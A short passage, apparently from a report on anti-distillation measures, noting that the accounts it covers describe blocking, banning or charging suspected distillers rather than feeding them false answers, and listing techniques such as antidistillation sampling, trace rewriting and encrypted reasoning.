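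The measures in these accounts restrict, block, ban or charge, and none of them gives a suspected distiller a false answer. The closest is in the February post, where Anthropic wrote that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. That description would fit antidistillation sampling, trace rewriting or encrypted reasoning equally well.
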